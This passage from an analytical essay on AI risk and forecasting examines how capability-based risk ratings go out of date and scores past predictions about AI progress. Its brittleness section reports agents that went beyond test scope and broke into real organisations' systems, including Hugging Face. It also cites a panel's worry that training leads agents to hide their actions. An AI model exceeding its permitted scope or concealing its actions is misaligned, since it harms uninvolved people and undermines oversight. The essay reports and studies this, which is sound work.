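With invented values of 1%, 10% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If a new model raises $c$ from 1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2.5%, fifty times as high. A rating based on good evidence about $a$ or $f$ would remain better supported, provided that evidence still applied to the new model. METR thought Anthropic lacked strong evidence of that kind, so a rise in capability would leave little support for the rating.

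Capability can also change abruptly. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. An assessment that OpenAI's models were incapable of such an attack would have been out of date by the next model. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its own argument, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

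METR's reviews of the risk from automated research show how a judgement can become outdated in this way. In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models was very low. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied partly on its own tests, which indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Neither judgement covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

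Developers who rate a threat as low because their models lack the necessary abilities should state which models the rating covers and which results would overturn it. They also need to repeat the tests before using each new model internally, because a model acting covertly could do harm inside the company before its public release.

### When brittleness does the harm

Failures under unfamiliar conditions can also be dangerous when people give an AI system access or authority it cannot handle reliably. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions invented facts, faulty code and misleading medical advice, and its experts found that no combination of current methods eliminates such failures, according to Inside Privacy. Agents add to the risk because they act with less supervision, so people have less time to step in. A single mistake can do a lot of damage when there are no retries, as driverless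 cars have shown.

Several of the security incidents of 2026 began with a change in conditions. In the four that Anthropic examined in September, an evaluation partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it broke into real organisations' systems. The same actions would have been harmless in the simulation. The incidents are not clear examples of brittleness, because a person might also have believed the instructions at first, but a careful person would probably have stopped on finding signs that the target was real.

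A false description cannot explain every case. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a different AISI test, in which the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

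Experts disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from poor precautions and how much from the models' goals. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told Congress that some of the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later retreated from that view. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considered both explanations after agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel describes neglected basic security as the immediate lesson, but is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but declined to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

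Brittleness may also favour attackers over defenders, because attackers can tolerate more mistakes. When an attacker's agent makes a mistake, the attacker usually loses one attempt, but a defender's agent may shut down a hospital's computers by mistaking ordinary traffic for an attack, or let an intruder in through a single blind spot. These risks may keep organisations from using AI to protect themselves. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

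## How forecasts that relied on brittleness have fared

The argument from brittleness also holds only if AI's weaknesses last for the whole forecast period. Sceptics and enthusiasts have made many predictions about this with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with events. Forecasts that AI would stay unreliable, that robots would stay clumsy and that the economy would barely change have mostly held so far. Progress in mathematics and programming mostly came sooner than forecast, in one case by 28 years, and people who expected rapid progress also underestimated it.

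### Marcus's lists and bets

In 2022 Marcus predicted that AI would not be able to do five things in 2029: follow the story of a film, answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check (The Next Web, 2022). In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three of the five before 2030 (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

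In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 of them with high confidence, and a year later counted 16 of those 17 as correct. Some were real tests, such as the prediction that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive that year. Others would have been hard to get wrong. For example, "Reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI" specifies no error rate, so it would have come true whether models made half as many mistakes or twice as many. Several concerned regulation, lawsuits and profits, which have little to do with how well models generalise.

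Marcus, the best-known critic of deep learning's generalisation, still thought AI could be harmful. In the same list, he forecast with low confidence that 2025 might well bring a large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part, which the argument from brittleness would rule out.

Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI when they made the bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. He gave odds of 10 to 1, which make sense only if he was at least 91% sure of winning. Forecasters on Metaculus put his chance of winning at 17%.

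A win for Marcus might be weak evidence of brittleness. Three of the tasks require AI to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. If the judges reject those three, Marcus wins even if AI does the other seven. The results on individual tasks will be more informative than who wins. For example, one task is to learn almost any new video game within hours, which tests whether AI can handle something unfamiliar. AI now seems close to doing that, judging by the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

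Marcus was most clearly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few people to predict that AI would soon solve important open problems. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of such problems.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that the method would carry over to other fields. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and on a library of over two million lines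 of mathematics written in Lean. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which used special-purpose methods that led to little else.

The point about human guidance is fair for this proof but does not apply equally to every result. Conover (2026) reports in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI had put thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier. The point about checking is stronger. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and METR's comparisons of verifiable tasks with tasks that need judgement support that prediction. It is narrower, though, than the 2018 claim that deep learning had no general way to handle what lay outside its training examples. A forecaster who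 holds the newer view should expect rapid progress wherever someone can build a good automatic check, including in parts of cyberattack.

### Brooks's thirty-two-year scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and founder of several robot companies, published predictions with dates attached and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well, though they had been a little too optimistic overall. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more ahead of their dates, six of them in his favour. The exception was a prediction that tourists would be making regular suborbital flights by 2026. The six include a prediction that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028, and another that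 no robot would carry a parcel from a van into a house before then. No laboratory had reliably demonstrated any of the tasks for the elderly.

Most of these predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a forecast for 2028 is correct if the event comes in 2028, in 2090 or never. The scorecard therefore shows that Brooks was rarely too pessimistic, which matters because many readers in 2018 thought he was, but not that his dates were accurate.

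Brooks also judges two of his own predictions generously. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling this, although they are deep learning systems. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, and he still lists this as open, although Waymo's offering looks very much like such a service. He objects that people help Waymo's cars remotely, so the verdict depends on how much help a car can have and still count as driverless.

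The robot predictions are the best evidence for forecasting from brittleness. Brooks points out that a four-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar house and open a door with a kind of handle the child has never seen, and that no robot can do this. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data to teach robots to use their hands, and predicts that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This kind of weakness would hinder an AI system that had to do laboratory work by itself, but it gives no protection against cyberattacks.

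### Critics who gave no date

Some of the best-known criticisms, including Ilya Sutskever's and Melanie Mitchell's, cannot be scored as forecasts. They described how poorly the models of the time generalised and did not predict how long the problem would last.

François Chollet publicly revised his view of language models after o3's results on his puzzles in December 2024. GPT-6 Astra later disproved ARC Prize's expectation that AI would need far more exploration than people to solve its new games.

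### What researchers and forecasters expected

In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Events have not refuted this view, but it is hard to refute because the question has no deadline and people can disagree about whether the reinforcement learning behind recent progress is a new method or a scaled-up current one.

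Todd reports that a December 2024 survey covered over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after the survey.

Todd's forecast was little better. He had argued in early 2025 that general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, but he gave only a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Although he was optimistic about AI, he inferred, as the sceptics did, that success on tests would not carry over to problems unlike those on the tests.

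Todd also scored forecasts of AI progress from LEAP, a panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are difficult tests of mathematics and programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
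| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

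Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, and the actual score nearly reached that level more than three years early. His forecasts on both tests were higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

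Todd scored his own forecasts and chose which others to discuss, so his assessment is not neutral. But he reports his own misses, and his numbers are specific enough that we can trust the direction of the error on these questions.

Forecasters who followed the trend closely also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The best measured horizon at the time was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she had raised her estimate above that to allow for a possible acceleration.

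METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and by 5 March Cotra called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed over 100 hours by the end of the year. The estimate was imprecise, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, but ten months remained and the model could already do most of METR's longest tasks. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, 12 hours in February would become about 80 by December. Her original forecast of 24 hours would have required progress to slow to one doubling in ten months.

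### Forecasts that were too fast

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Coding agents became useful, but Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* notes that no equivalent appeared for other kinds of work. In one case, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. This is a good example of how brittleness can make a forecast fail, since anyone who can use a website can use a drop-down menu.

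AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of its five settled forecasts as misses, including Altman's. Two of the other misses were predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The one success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions and has AI models check its verdicts, so the 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

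The site's verdict on radiologists also depends on which question is asked. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The site counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows that the advice was wrong, but it doesn't measure how well a network reads scans, because radiologists do more than read scans and demand for scans can grow.

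Forecasts of small economic effects have done well. Todd and most of the panel expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Marcus correctly predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025. Poor generalisation is one possible reason the effects have been small, but companies also take time to reorganise around a new technology, so the accuracy of these forecasts does not establish that poor generalisation was the cause. AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected over the same period.

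### How closely events have followed AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and progress becoming extremely fast. It makes enough dated predictions for the group to compare actual progress with the scenario. In its mid-2026 update, the group estimated that progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

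Individual predictions varied widely around the average. Todd notes that the scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had assumed, partly because its estimate of the initial speedup was too high. The scenario also had China merging its AI companies' projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened.

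The group's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The later update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. It puts the milestone in mid-2027 if events keep to 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

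The update also offers a simple calculation from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Let $U_0$ be today's uplift, $U_{AC}$ the uplift at the milestone, and $d$ the time in which $U-1$ doubles. The wait is then

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. That puts the milestone about 21 months away, in roughly spring 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Staff at Anthropic put it at 4 in a survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought its sample was biased towards people whom AI helped less. An uplift of 1.2 would lengthen the wait to 33 months.

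Two other methods, based on time horizons and on company revenue, gave similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. But the same people estimated the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views. One of the forecasters lowered the model's 70% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 to 60% to allow for what the model leaves out. All the dates assume that companies go as fast as the technology permits, without government limits or voluntary pauses.

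Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, disagreed with the scenario in October 2025, and FutureSearch (2025) describes his timelines for coding agents as much longer. Asked about the bottleneck, he answered, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch had contributed to the scenario's forecast, and expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long as the other contributors expected. Neither Karpathy nor FutureSearch has been proved wrong, because AI has not yet reached the milestone, but the AI Futures Project's dates have moved away from theirs since January.

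### Present failures and lasting limits

In many of the forecasts that were too slow, the forecaster assumed that AI would remain unable to do something it could not yet do. When agents disappointed in 2025, Marcus told Newport that the technology behind them would never be capable of what companies had promised. The failures were real, and anyone planning to replace staff that year needed to know about them, but there was much less evidence that the technology would never succeed. Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen since then, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit, although passing some freelance projects is still a long way from doing a whole job.

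To predict that a weakness will last, a forecaster needs a reason why developers cannot train it away. Brooks gives one for robot hands. He argues that the companies lack the right data about force and touch, and that a robot learns from its falls more slowly and expensively than a program learns from failed tests. The researchers who forecast 2054 for a Millennium problem may have had reasons too. Todd gives reasons for his own forecast, but the gap they described closed along with the rest.

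People who expected too much often made a different mistake by treating benchmark scores as a measure of real-world ability. A model that does well on neat tasks may still fail to use a drop-down menu, or lack the context that an employee has. Naam's comparison of time horizons with company records is about this error. Sceptics have usually been better at avoiding it, which explains much of their success in predicting that agents would be unreliable and economic effects small.

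Correcting one of these mistakes can lead to the other. Someone who has learned from FrontierMath not to predict slow progress on benchmarks may expect AI to replace office workers as soon as a score reaches 90%. Others may stop checking whether agents still fail because they watched them fail in 2025.

### No scale with equal steps

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability can show how far wrong each forecast was, because none has equal steps. A one-degree rise on a thermometer is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but nobody knows whether a rise from 10% to 20% on a benchmark is the same improvement as one from 80% to 90%. The scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

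The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to solve this by assuming that a model of ability $C$, tested on a benchmark of difficulty $D$, gets a score $s$ such that

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \alpha\,(C-D)$$

where $\alpha$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With $\alpha = 1$, going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 units of ability and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Todd says he learned this lesson the hard way. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step that would be followed by another of two points, when he should have expected the next doubling.

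That correction improves forecasts of scores, but Lewis's objection still applies to what the units mean. The choice of curve is a convention, and other curves would fit the data about as well but put different distances between the models.

Lewis shows that time horizons can mislead if we read them as amounts of ability, even though hours are real units. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so on that reading the improvement between two successive models would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, steady improvement in AI would appear as exponential growth in its time horizon.

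Lewis also questions whether progress sped up in 2024, although both measures indicate that it did. Benchmarks introduced from 2024 onward concentrated on mathematics, code and reasoning, where the new models were strongest, and they separate models more sharply than the older benchmarks do. METR's tests have a similar transition between very short tasks and longer ones. The two measures may therefore share a distortion instead of confirming each other. Lewis calls the evidence for such a distortion far from conclusive.

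The forecast of 2054 was still wrong, because whether AI has solved a problem by a given date does not depend on the scale used to measure progress. But claims that progress is accelerating or stalling are weaker if they rest only on the shape of a graph, since a different scale can change that shape.

### How much the record says about the next few years

The list of misses looks long, but many of them have the same cause. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the Millennium problem and METR's software tasks all reward skills that developers can train with automatic checks. A forecaster who underestimated that training would get all of them wrong together. If the errors on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information as

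$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, are worth fewer than two.

The timing of the scoring also biases the result. A forecast that AI will solve a problem in 2054 can turn out too slow in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2054 has passed. Almost all the distant forecasts that can be scored early are therefore ones that underestimated progress. Predictions for a single year are biased the other way, because bold claims about a year such as 2025 attract attention and turn out wrong by the end of it. The choice of forecast horizon can make either side look bad.

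Forecasters also learn from their errors. Cotra raised her estimate fourfold within two months, and Todd thinks his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025. Adjusting current forecasts further because earlier ones underestimated the pace of progress could overshoot.

The record is thinnest on the capabilities that matter most for serious threats, such as acting unnoticed for months or guiding a novice through laboratory work. Few people have made dated public forecasts about these capabilities, and companies cannot test them as freely as mathematical ability. The bet between Marcus and Brundage, which judges will decide after the end of 2027, will add some results on work that software cannot easily check, including legal briefs, obituaries and questions about new novels.
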